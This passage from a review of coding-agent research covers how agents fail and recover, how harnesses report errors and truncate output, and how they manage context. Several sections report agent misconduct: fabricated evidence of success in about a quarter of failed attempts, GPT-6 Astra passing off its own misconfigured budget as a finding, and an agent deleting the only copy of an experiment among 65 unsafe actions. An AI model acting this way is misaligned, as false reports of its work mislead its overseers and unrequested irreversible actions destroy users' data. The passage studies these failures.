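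Some failures may have no decisive error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 attempts, 1,851 of them at Terminal-Bench tasks and most of the rest at SWE-bench tasks. Their annotators looked for the first mistake, judging each step by what the agent knew at the time. In about 43% of failed attempts, they found no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failure, so some of their labels may single out one of several errors that mattered. The two studies are not fully independent, since both reused published collections of Terminal-Bench attempts, which may overlap.

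### After lock-in

Only 18% of the failed attempts in Zhao and colleagues' data ended soon after lock-in. The next table shows the main activity in the remaining steps. "Wasted steps" are all steps after lock-in, added up across all failed attempts.

| What the agent mainly did | Share of failed attempts | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
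| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Of these failures, misdiagnosis wasted the most effort. An agent that has misidentified the cause can keep producing plausible repairs for a long time unless something makes it test its diagnosis or start again.

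Fabrication was more common than the table indicates because it often accompanied another activity. Including those cases, 26% of failed attempts contained it. In 84% of these attempts, it began at or after lock-in, and the median onset was the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues take this as proof that fabrication is a consequence of failure and not a cause. The timing is consistent with that, but annotators recognize lock-in by the agent no longer correcting its error, which is also true of an agent that starts inventing results. In some attempts, fabrication may have ended the chance of recovery.

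A harness could save the wasted steps if it could recognize lock-in as it happened. To test this, Zhao and colleagues truncated the records of 600 attempts, half of them failures, at various points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each truncated record and judged whether the attempt had already locked in, without knowing how it ended. It caught 18.2% of the locked-in attempts when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when given the task's core requirements. When it reported lock-in, it was right 82% of the time, but it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they locked in.

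The requirements helped most where the agent had neglected one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. For environmental obstacles, which show up in the agent's behavior anyway, they made little difference (38% to 42%). Finding the first mistake is hard even with a complete record of the attempt. When Rahman and colleagues tested six models on this task, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the best result was 32.3% on Terminal-Bench and 26.8% on SWE-bench. A 4-billion-parameter model did better after training on annotated attempts. When it chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

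### What recovered attempts have in common

Errors alone do not separate success from failure, since 71% of successful attempts in Zhao and colleagues' data recovered from at least one. The recovery rate was much lower. About 433 attempts succeeded after an error, against 1,184 failures, so only about 27% of the attempts with an error succeeded. Rahman and colleagues report a similar figure, 30.5%, for attempts that succeeded after a first mistake.

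Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that harnesses cap the effort an agent spends on a repair. But easy errors take less time to fix, and half of the successful recoveries lasted at least 5 steps. Setting a cap requires knowing how often a repair that has already lasted, say, 8 steps still succeeds, which can't be worked out from the two medians.

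Successful and failed attempts differed most strikingly in how they responded to error signals, such as a failed command or test. Both received these signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Among successes, 92% responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failures. The researchers conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it.

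Part of this gap comes from how it was measured. A successful attempt has no lock-in, so a response counts at any point. In a failed attempt, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, and the first visible sign often came after that. The agent in the git repository could not have responded in time to a message that appeared 17 steps after lock-in. A useful response can also postpone lock-in, or prevent the failure and so move the attempt into the successful group.

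An attempt with more signals also gives the agent more chances to respond. Suppose every agent has a 40% chance of responding to any given signal. The chance of at least one response is then 40% in an attempt with one signal and 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 92%, in an attempt with five. Equally responsive agents could therefore produce a contrast close to the observed 92% against 37%. Nobody has published the counts needed to tell how much of the observed gap this explains. Responding to errors very likely makes some difference, but probably less than the gap suggests.

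Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from 1,805 attempts by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Successful attempts averaged 2.09 errors and failed ones 2.71, but agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful attempts and 73.5% of those in failed ones. Snorkel sells training data and environments to model developers, so it has an interest in presenting recovery as a skill to train. The comparison is also partly circular, because an agent that completes the task has almost necessarily dealt with any error that mattered.

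Failed attempts in Snorkel's data averaged about 0.72 unrecovered errors each (2.71 × 0.265), so at least 28% of them must have had none. Those attempts failed for some reason that did not register as an unrecovered error, which can happen when an agent fixes every crash but builds the wrong thing.

Recovery rates varied widely by type of error. Agents recovered from 96% of errors caused by a missing permission to execute a file, usually with a single `chmod` command, and from 85% of errors in how they called command-line programs. They recovered from only 41% of process crashes and 16% of failures to resolve a network address, though these two rates are based on just 39 and 38 cases. Recovery was easiest when the error message identified the problem, a standard fix existed and the error had damaged nothing.

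A failed run alone is a poor guide to whether an agent will solve its task. Chen, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *Unveiling Pitfalls*, counted Python errors in 3,977 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by eight agents from late 2024 and early 2025. The agents solved 54.61% of tasks when they hit an error and 54.42% when they hit none. Their success rate was 58.6% with one or two errors, 52.1% with six to ten, 37.2% with eleven to fifteen and 22.6% with more than twenty.

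Task difficulty, rather than the errors themselves, could explain this decline, because harder tasks produce more errors. Attempts with more errors also took more steps, but longer attempts are not necessarily worse. Zhao and colleagues cite Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 attempts, in which longer attempts were more likely to fail overall but less likely to fail after controlling for task difficulty. Task difficulty could also explain the differences Zhao and colleagues found between successful and failed attempts.

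Feedback from the environment may matter more to recovery than whether the agent notices its mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' SWE-bench attempts, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, yet solved the task in 72% of cases. On Terminal-Bench they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. The researchers attribute this to the tests and error traces in software projects, which reveal errors the model's reasoning misses and confirm when a fix works. They also say the pattern depends on the task and not on the harness, since it appeared in all four harnesses they examined. But those harnesses ran on different mixes of tasks, so the data can't clearly separate the effect of the task from that of the harness. A harness can also create feedback, for instance by running the tests after every edit.

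Some recoveries do damage that pass rates don't measure. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space, deleted the largest folder it could find, and then completed the task. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The researchers' audit found 65 unsafe actions. The task required none of them, and 75% were irreversible.

### Resuming from a failed attempt

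All of these studies observe agents without intervening, so they can't establish whether a failed attempt was still recoverable. Hu, Li and colleagues come closer in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (October 2026), an experiment on computer-use agents, which operate desktop applications mainly through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They collected 619 failed attempts by six models and identified the root error in each. After repairing unrelated earlier mistakes, they restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root error and let the same model continue. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the three strongest models then completed the task.

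| Steps after the root error | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.4 | 25.8 | 21.7 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 16.9 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 0 |

These states all came from failed attempts, yet the same model sometimes succeeded on a second try, even from a state 20 steps after the error. This supports the suspicion that many "locked-in" attempts are recoverable in principle, although these were desktop tasks, which differ from coding.

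Hu and colleagues describe the drop at 25 steps as a collapse. Their harness kept only the last 20 screenshots, so by then the model could no longer see the one that showed the error. That explanation is plausible, but the published rates and totals imply that the three zeros in the last column come from fewer than twenty cases altogether. With so few cases, a continued gradual decline would look much the same.

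The experiment also separates noticing an error from locating and repairing it. The researchers repeated each case with a hint that an earlier error existed, and again with a hint that gave the error's step, application and type. The three strongest models together recovered in 18.0% of cases without a hint, 24.3% with the general hint and 36.8% with the detailed one. Locating the error was therefore a bigger obstacle than noticing it. Even with the detailed hint, the models still failed in 63% of cases.

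The kind of error also mattered here. Of the 48 unaided recoveries that began right after the root error, 33 were from slips such as a wrong click, which are visible on the screen, and none were from a flawed plan.

Training can improve recovery separately from general skill. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 examples of successful recoveries, and its unaided recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.33%. Training on ordinary successful attempts raised the model's success on fresh tasks from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%.

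### The strongest models of late 2026

No comparable study covers the newest models. The nearest evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But Epoch graded the finished work and did not count errors or recoveries, so the results can't show whether recovery rates have improved.

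An example from a month earlier resembles the false premises in Zhao and colleagues' data. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

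## Tools and error messages: what the model learns from a failed run

When a program crashes, the model learns about the crash only from what the harness puts into the next observation. Many of the failed attempts in Zhao and colleagues' data contained error signals that the agent did not act on in time. The text the harness returned may be part of the reason, since two harnesses can run the same failing command and give the model very different amounts of information.

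### From a crash to an observation

When a program ends, it leaves an exit code and two streams of text. The exit code is a whole number, and by convention zero means success. Standard output normally carries results, and standard error carries warnings and error messages. Many programs also write ordinary progress messages to standard error, so text there doesn't prove that anything went wrong. When an unhandled error stops a Python program, standard error usually ends with a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress, with file names and line numbers, followed by the error itself.

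For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness for experiments and published the exact description of each tool. The shell tool returns the exit code, standard output and standard error, and the harness marks the result as an error whenever the exit code is not zero.

Treating every nonzero exit code as an error catches most crashes, but it can also flag harmless commands and miss real failures. The search program `grep` exits with code 1 when it finds no match, so the harness would mark a harmless search as an error. If the model runs `pytest | tail -n 50` to get only the end of a long test log, the shell by default reports the exit code of `tail`, the last program in the pipeline. That code is zero when `tail` succeeds, even if tests failed, so the model has to find the failures in the text.

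Sometimes the exit code is almost the only clue. When Linux kills a process because memory has run out, the process cannot write a stack trace, and the shell typically reports code 137. A model that can interpret this code (128 plus 9, the number of the kill signal) can identify memory as a possible cause. If the harness reports only "command failed", it removes that clue. Such crashes may be one reason the agents in Snorkel AI's data recovered from only 41% of process crashes.

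### One failing test, returned in two ways

Suppose a project has a function, `parse_size`, that converts text such as "2 GB" into a number of bytes, and one of its tests fails. A harness could return only this:

```
1 test failed
```

If the harness reports only that a test failed, the model can't tell why. The function may return a wrong number or crash, the test may contain a mistake, or a missing package may have stopped the test before it called the function. It makes sense to rerun the test with more output, but that uses up a step to get information the harness already had. The model may instead make a hasty guess at a fix.

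Another harness could return a trimmed stack trace:

```
tests/test_sizes.py:14: in test_decimal
    assert parse_size("1.5 GB") == 1_500_000_000
src/sizes.py:8: in parse_size
    return int(number) * UNITS[unit]
E   ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: '1.5'
```

The output now shows that the test reached the function and that line 8 of `sizes.py` crashed because `int` cannot convert text with a decimal point. Sizes such as "2 GB" probably work. The assertion, the line in the test that specifies what must be true, gives the right answer as 1.5 billion, so a gigabyte in this project is 10<sup>9</sup> bytes, not 2<sup>30</sup>.

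The assertion also helps the model avoid a bad repair. Replacing `int(number)` with `int(float(number))` removes the error, but the function then truncates 1.5 to 1 and returns one billion. With the expected value in its context, the model can detect this before running anything. With only the last line of the trace, it would need another failed run to detect it.

Real runs are often less informative than this one. Lin and colleagues found that only 48.8% of the runs in which Claude Code tried to reproduce a bug gave it useful information about the bug's location. Some tools are built to give more information. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to other software until it crashes, supplies a concrete input that triggers the failure.

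### Long logs

Most observations are short. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analyzed 600 published attempts by Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5 in the harnesses OpenHands and SWE-agent. The median observation had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness, and about nine in ten had fewer than 1,300. The longest had 33,494. Large build logs appeared only near the 99th percentile, but the median attempt lasted between 60 and 134 steps. If one observation in a hundred is a huge log, the average attempt contains about one, and that log may well contain the error.

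Harnesses truncate long output to save space in the context window, and the best part to keep depends on the program. For a Python program it is usually the end, as in the *autoresearch* example. A compiler often reports the real mistake first and then dozens of errors it caused. A test suite may print the useful trace in the middle and a bare summary at the end.

Agent frameworks handle long output differently. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined the code of seven frameworks. One of them, langchain-core, has a truncation function that keeps only the first 500 characters, which would remove the error from almost any Python stack trace. Another, smolagents, deletes the middle of any observation longer than 20,000 characters. Three don't truncate at all, so long output fills up the context window. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), Mini-SWE-agent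 keeps the beginning and end of output longer than 10,000 characters. That seems a sensible default, though it can still lose a failure reported in the middle.

A model can ask for the missing part, but this takes extra steps. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* reports an experiment in which agents made 53 tool calls when a truncation fault in the harness was repaired and 68 when it was left in. The number rose to 76 when the researchers left the fault in and also reversed the order of the data, so that the harness cut off different parts.

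The wording of the truncation notice may also matter. In Kumar's data, agents narrowed their query in 76.9% of cases after a notice that included guidance, compared with 44.0% after a marker showing only that text was missing. The notices came from two harnesses that also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but a sentence of guidance is easy to add.

Some harnesses replace the whole output with a summary. The one described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps a command's output if it is at most 100 characters long and otherwise gives the number of lines. It moves output above 8,000 characters to a file. An earlier version kept everything, and the output of a single test suite could take up 30,000 tokens. Summarizing saves many tokens, but a line count is no more useful for diagnosing a failed test than "1 test failed". A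 harness that summarizes this way needs an exception for failures, or a model that reliably looks up the details.

It is unclear whether the size limit affects pass rates. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 tasks and reports the result as inconclusive. The researchers had stored only a preview of up to 2,000 characters for each observation, so they could not tell whether any output had reached the 30,000-byte limit.

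### Time-outs and silence

A program that never finishes would block the loop, so the harness has to stop it. Fan and colleagues' harness kills a command after 120 seconds unless the model sets a longer limit, up to 600 seconds. It then returns any output the program had printed, with a flag marking the time-out. Without this flag, the model could treat a partial log as complete.

Even with the flag, the model has to work out whether the program was stuck or just slow. The last line printed may help, but many programs hold output in memory before writing it, and killing them loses whatever is still there. If the model wrongly decides the program was slow, it will waste another ten minutes waiting.

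Empty output is harder to interpret. Many Unix commands print nothing when they succeed, so treating empty output as success is usually right, but it was wrong in the git attempt described earlier, in which GPT-5 stayed in the wrong folder without noticing. Displaying the current folder after every command would have helped, but an exit code would not have, because the final command had succeeded.

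### Checks that a harness can add

*SWE-agent* (2024), by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, introduced an early and influential coding harness of the same name. They argued that language models, like people, need interfaces designed for them, and called theirs an agent-computer interface. It showed files 100 lines at a time, limited the number of search results and ended each observation with the open file and the current folder. If a command printed nothing, the harness returned a message that it had run without output. The harness also checked the syntax after every edit, rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error and returned the error so that the model could try again.

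These features made a clear difference at the time. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The same model solved 15.0% in SWE-agent without the syntax check, and 11.0% with only a shell. But GPT-4 Turbo is very weak by 2026 standards, and some of SWE-agent's developers later built mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special tools. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also treats such interfaces as transitional, but for a different reason. It argues that developers should redesign software itself so that agents can use it directly.

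Fan and colleagues' harness keeps the loop running when a tool call fails. If the model tries to read a file that does not exist, the harness catches the error and returns it to the model as an observation, often with a suggestion. The model can then correct the path, whereas an uncaught exception would have ended the attempt.

When the model changes a Python file with one of the editing tools, the harness runs a quick check and adds any syntax errors, undefined names or unused imports to the result. The model can fix these before it uses a step to run the tests. The check doesn't execute the code, so it would find nothing wrong with the `int(float(number))` repair.

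The harness also refuses to edit an existing file unless the model has read all of it during the current session. It stores a fingerprint of the contents and refuses the edit if something else has changed the file since. These checks keep the model from overwriting code it hasn't read or changes made since it read the file.

All of this applies only to edits made with the editing tools. If the model changes a file with a shell command such as `sed -i`, the harness neither requires it to read the file first nor checks the syntax afterwards.

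### What feedback added at Meta

The best measurement of how much such feedback helps comes from an agent that Meta built to repair failing tests in the company's own code. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, tested it on 123 real failures in 15 programming languages. The agent used Llama models, which are far less capable than those of December 2026. It had 15 tools and started with the stack trace of the failing test, so it had some information about the problem even without further feedback.

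The researchers varied the feedback the agent received after each edit. If static analysis, which examines code without running it and is usually more thorough than the syntax checks above, found errors, the harness told the model that the edit had gone through but that it should review the errors listed. Test feedback was either "All tests passed" or details of the failure, such as an assertion message or stack trace.

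| Feedback after edits | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of five attempts | Typical number of iterations per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Tests | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 |

Test feedback raised the share of tasks solved by 15.4 percentage points, and static analysis raised it by 5.6. Using both solved two fewer of the 123 tasks than test feedback alone, which is too small a difference to show that static analysis interferes with test feedback. Meta chose the combination for production because it reduced errors during attempts and solved almost as many tasks.

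The agent also worked for almost twice as long with test feedback, so some of the gain may come from having more tries. But feedback gave this agent about the same improvement as repeated attempts did, in far fewer iterations. Five separate attempts without feedback took about 34 iterations in total and solved 46.3% of the tasks, barely more than one attempt with test feedback solved in about 12 iterations.

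The same tests provided the feedback and decided whether the repair counted. This is realistic when the task is to fix a known failing test, but an agent working from a bug report usually lacks such reliable feedback. That probably explains much of the contrast with the experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which running code made little difference, though their stronger models may also have needed feedback less.

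Better tests can recover some of this value. Tao and colleagues trained their Qwen agent to write tests, and the share of its tests that failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. Their untrained repair agent, working without tests, had a pass rate of 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified. A trained repair agent working with the trained test writer reached 72.6%, though part of this gain comes from training the repair agent.

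Feedback doesn't help if the model can't write its repair in a format the harness accepts. In a separate test on 210 editing tasks, Maddila and colleagues gave Llama-405B the right file and detailed instructions, and varied only the format of the edit. The model solved 53% of the tasks when it wrote the old text and its replacement, 30% when it used git's standard diff format, and 26% when it specified changes by line number. The git format also requires line numbers, and the model sometimes gave ones that did not exist.

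### Predefined tools or a bare shell

A model that can write shell commands can read, search and edit files without separate tools. Fan and colleagues tested whether such tools help. They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion) on all the tasks of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The study has 22 settings for each of the eight pairs of model and benchmark, 176 in total. Twenty of the 22 combine five ways of managing context with four context window sizes, one removes the planning tool, and one leaves the model with only a shell for working on files. The table compares pass rates, in percent, for this last setting and the full set of tools, both with a context window of 128,000 tokens.

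| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the predefined tools raised the smallest Nemotron model's score by 15.0 points. The largest model scored 3.6 points higher with only the shell, at 53% lower cost. Both score differences are statistically significant. The 120B model's result fell in between, with a small advantage for the tools that could be due to chance.

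The large model saved money with the shell because it did more in each command. Its largest edit in an attempt had a median length of 54 lines with the shell and 18 with the editing tools, and it re-edited files less often with the shell (1.5 times per task instead of 4.6). It also managed without the automatic syntax check, which covers only the editing tools.

The small 30B model kept calling tools from its training that the harness no longer offered. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended after such a call, and the average attempt shrank from 71 steps to 15. Its low score therefore partly reflects these early endings, not just poor knowledge of shell commands. A harness that responded to these calls with a list of the available tools might have kept more attempts going.

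Mistral's results are unusual. Without the tools, its score fell by 23.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but rose by 6.7 on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of work in the two benchmarks. With all the tools, Mistral used the shell for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40.4% on SWE-bench, where it relied more on the tools for reading, searching and editing. Removing those tools therefore took away much more of what it normally did on SWE-bench.

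The loss on SWE-bench seems to occur before Mistral changes any code. With only the shell, it ended 32.8% of its attempts without editing a file, compared with 1.2% with the tools. Among the attempts in which it did edit a file, it solved about 68% with the shell and 69% with the tools. Those attempts may have been at easier tasks, but the figures suggest that once Mistral had found what to repair, it could repair it about as well through the shell as with the tools. The gain on Terminal-Bench is six tasks out of 89 and is not statistically significant, so Mistral may not actually do better with the shell there.

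Taking the tools away also removes the syntax check and the rule about reading files first, and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions to match. They acknowledge that the experiment measures the combined effect of all these changes. They ran each setting only once per task.

### Taking tools away from Claude Opus 5

For a much stronger model, removing the file-editing tools or the shell made no visible difference. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had expected to take more than an hour. It solved 36, 35 and 35 tasks in three evaluations with the normal tools, 36 and 37 in two evaluations without the file-editing tools, and 34 in one evaluation without the shell.

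The result without the shell is more surprising because the model could no longer run tests. It wrote about twice as much reasoning as usual, a median of 10,031 tokens per task compared with 4,916 to 5,927. It may have worked out what the code would do instead of running it. An earlier system did about equally well with a simulated tester as with a real compiler, and *Code as Agent Harness* raises the question of when such simulation can replace execution.

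A set of 45 tasks is too small to rule out a modest effect. Liu and Han calculate that a real difference of 13 points between two harnesses would be statistically significant only about half the time. But with a loss like Mistral's, Claude Opus 5 would have solved about ten fewer tasks, and nothing close to that happened. This experiment, like the one by Lin and colleagues, covers only bug fixes.

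### The same refusal, two responses

The same error message can affect models differently. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, Zarzycki (2026) found a natural experiment on this within a larger comparison of small models. Codex's instructions told the model to edit files with a tool called `apply_patch`, but its list of available tools usually omitted it, so a model that followed the instructions got a refusal. Zarzycki selected attempts with matching instructions, the same list of tools and the same refusal, 285 by Qwen3-Coder-30B and 82 by gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

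After the refusal, gpt-oss requested the missing tool again in 91.5% of its attempts, compared with 7.7% for Qwen. Still, gpt-oss often found another way eventually. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model had tried to edit a file by other means.

| Steps after the refusal | Qwen3-Coder-30B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 66.0% | 37.8% |
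| 10 | 73.0% | 65.9% |
| Rest of the attempt | 73.7% | 80.5% |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be chance. Zarzycki counted attempted edits, some of which may have failed, so the table shows that the models resumed work but not that they fixed the bug. In one successful attempt, Qwen responded to the refusal by reading and searching the code, then made the change with `sed` in the shell.

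Qwen also met the refusal on many tasks where gpt-oss did not, which could have distorted the comparison. But on the 63 tasks where both met it, Qwen had tried to edit within three steps in 40 cases and gpt-oss in 14. By the end of the attempt, Qwen had tried in 50 cases and gpt-oss in 49. So gpt-oss was mainly slower to try an edit, and that delay matters most when the harness allows few steps.

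The harness is partly responsible for this. Its instruction to use `apply_patch` stayed in the input after every refusal, so gpt-oss was still doing as instructed. The obvious remedy is to remove the instruction, or at least to mention the shell in the refusal.

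## Keeping a long attempt within the model's context window

Whatever the harness returns after a failed run normally stays in the record, and the model receives it again at every later step. If a test suite prints 4,000 tokens and the agent runs it 20 times, the output takes up 80,000 tokens, although 19 of the 20 logs describe earlier versions of the code. If the first log arrives at step 10 of a 110-step attempt, the harness sends it 100 times, which adds up to 400,000 input tokens.

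Observations make up most of the record, about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent step according to *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company JetBrains. Liu and Han found that with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the input grew by a median of 1,037 tokens per step in mini-SWE-agent and 1,308 in Claude Code. At the lower rate, a 128,000-token window fills after roughly 120 steps, fewer than the 141 this model took on an average hard task.

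A harness without context management has to end the attempt when the context window is full. Long inputs are also expensive well before then. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, on three open models, generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

### Does a longer input make the model worse?

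A third reason to shorten the record may be that models use long inputs badly. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave agents tasks with increasingly long descriptions of their environment. Most models solved over 70% of the tasks at 8,000 tokens, but average accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew. The gap between models also widened from about 32,000 tokens, and in the longest settings the strongest models, such as GPT-5.2, were two to three times as accurate as the open ones. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still lose accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and do worst when the sentence they need is near the middle of the input.

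Part of the explanation may be that models reason less when the input is longer. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and much longer inputs shortened it by half. Accuracy dropped mainly on medium and hard problems.

But long attempts differ from short ones in more than input length, and two studies from September 2026 tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of the other differences. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on business decisions that required between 2 and 32 dependent steps. With an unmodified record, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding the input did not change this rate by a statistically significant amount. When the harness compressed the record, the decline was steeper, with each doubling cutting the odds by half.

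*ProgramDistill* (2026) reports something similar for coding. Its tasks require an agent to restore between one and eight layers of missing functions in a web application. From the shallowest to the deepest tasks, the median input per step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the growth in input came by depth 4, but the score kept falling beyond that depth. The score also fell with depth among attempts with inputs of similar length.

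A long input probably does some harm, but the number of dependent steps seems to do more, and shortening the record doesn't reduce that number. Context management is better supported as a way to avoid overflow and save money.

### Elision, recall and summarization

Elision replaces the body of an old tool result with a short stub. The tool call stays, and so does everything the model wrote. In the simplest version, which Lindenbauer and colleagues call observation masking, the harness keeps the newest *M* observations and elides the rest. At step *t*, the model receives for each earlier step *i*

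*o′<sub>i</sub>* = stub if *i* < *t* − *M*, and *o<sub>i</sub>* otherwise.

In Fan and colleagues' harness, the stub shows how many lines and characters were removed and includes an instruction to reread the file or rerun the command if the model needs the content.

Recall lets the model retrieve text that the harness has elided. The harness saves the original outside the model's input, puts an identifier in the stub that replaces it, and gives the model a tool that returns the full text for that identifier.

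Summarization replaces a stretch of the record, including the model's own words, with a shorter text that a language model writes. Fan and colleagues' harness prompts the same model, in a separate call without tools, for a summary under fixed headings such as the goal, the files touched, errors and their fixes, and the next step. For later compressions, it sends the model the old summary and the new material to produce an updated summary.

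Elision needs no model call and can't introduce a false statement, but it removes only tool results. The model's own text keeps accumulating, so the record still grows, though more slowly. Summarization can keep the record below a fixed size indefinitely.

### The staged algorithm in a 128,000-token window

Fan and colleagues combine all three mechanisms and use the cheap one first. Their thresholds are shares of the usable window. If all 128,000 tokens are usable, the harness does the following after every step:

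1. It adds the model's latest text, its tool calls and the results to the record. If the model has called the recall tool, the harness puts the saved original back.
2. It protects the instructions, the task and the newest 38,400 tokens (30%), or at least the last two steps. Everything between the task and this recent part is the middle.
3. If the record has reached 76,800 tokens (60%), the harness saves every bulky tool result in the middle and leaves a stub in its place.
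4. If the record is still at 108,800 tokens (85%) or more, the harness has the model summarize the oldest part of the middle.

Suppose the instructions and the task take 4,000 tokens. When the record reaches 76,800 tokens, the middle holds 34,400. If 28,000 of these are bulky tool results and the stubs that replace them need 1,000, elision brings the record down to 49,800 tokens, and the agent can continue for perhaps another 27 steps before the harness has to elide again. Each round leaves behind the model's own text, small results and stubs. The harness summarizes only when these leftovers exceed about 66,400 tokens, since the instructions, the task and the recent part take up the other 42,400. At a few hundred tokens of leftovers per step, many attempts would end before the harness had to summarize.

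Changing an old entry also interrupts caching, because the server must reprocess everything after the first new stub. These interruptions stay rare if the harness waits until a threshold and then replaces many results with stubs at once.

### What context management adds at each window size

Fan and colleagues compared four methods against a harness that ends the attempt when the window is full: elision alone, elision with recall, summarization alone, and the staged combination. They used three Nemotron-3 models and Mistral Medium 3.5. The table shows how many percentage points the methods added on average.

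| Context window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The gain shrinks as fewer attempts overflow. Without management, 78.7% of SWE-bench attempts overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest (61.0% and 12.1% on Terminal-Bench). No attempts overflowed with any of the four methods. In the smallest window, most unmanaged SWE-bench attempts ended while the agent was still looking for the code to change. This hurt the most capable Nemotron model most. It solved only 6.4% of the tasks, fewer than the smallest model's 9.4%, probably because it had read more before its first edit. With summarization, it solved 58.4%.

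A managed small window still performs worse than a large one. The same model scored between 65.2% and 67.4% using the four methods with a 128,000-token window.

Adding recall to elision had no measurable benefit. It did better than elision alone in 15 settings, worse in 14 and the same in three. In 36 of the 64 settings where the recall tool was available, no model called it. Models averaged about one call per two attempts at 32,000 tokens and fewer than one per hundred attempts at 128,000. Most calls came from the smallest model, and the setting with the most calls (4.3 per attempt) scored 3.4 points below elision alone. Models may not need recall much because they can reread a file from disk, which also gives them its current version.

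The staged method solved about as many tasks as the other three and was the cheapest in seven of the eight pairs of model and benchmark. Elision alone let the record grow to nearly the full 32,000 tokens, which made every step expensive, while staging needed fewer summaries than summarization alone. Each setting ran only once per task, so differences of a few points between the four methods are weak evidence that one is better.

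Lewis (2026) found the same pattern with a different method in *Same Model, Different Harness*. Lewis's harness starts shortening tool results when the context window is half full. It keeps the newest four whole and cuts older ones to their beginning and end, with a length limit that halves each time a result's age doubles. In one attempt, the model eventually saw 512 characters of a 26,684-character result. The comparison harness kept everything and stopped when the window was full. The table shows how many tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved completely.

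| Benchmark | Context window | Full record | Shortened record |
|---|---|---|---|
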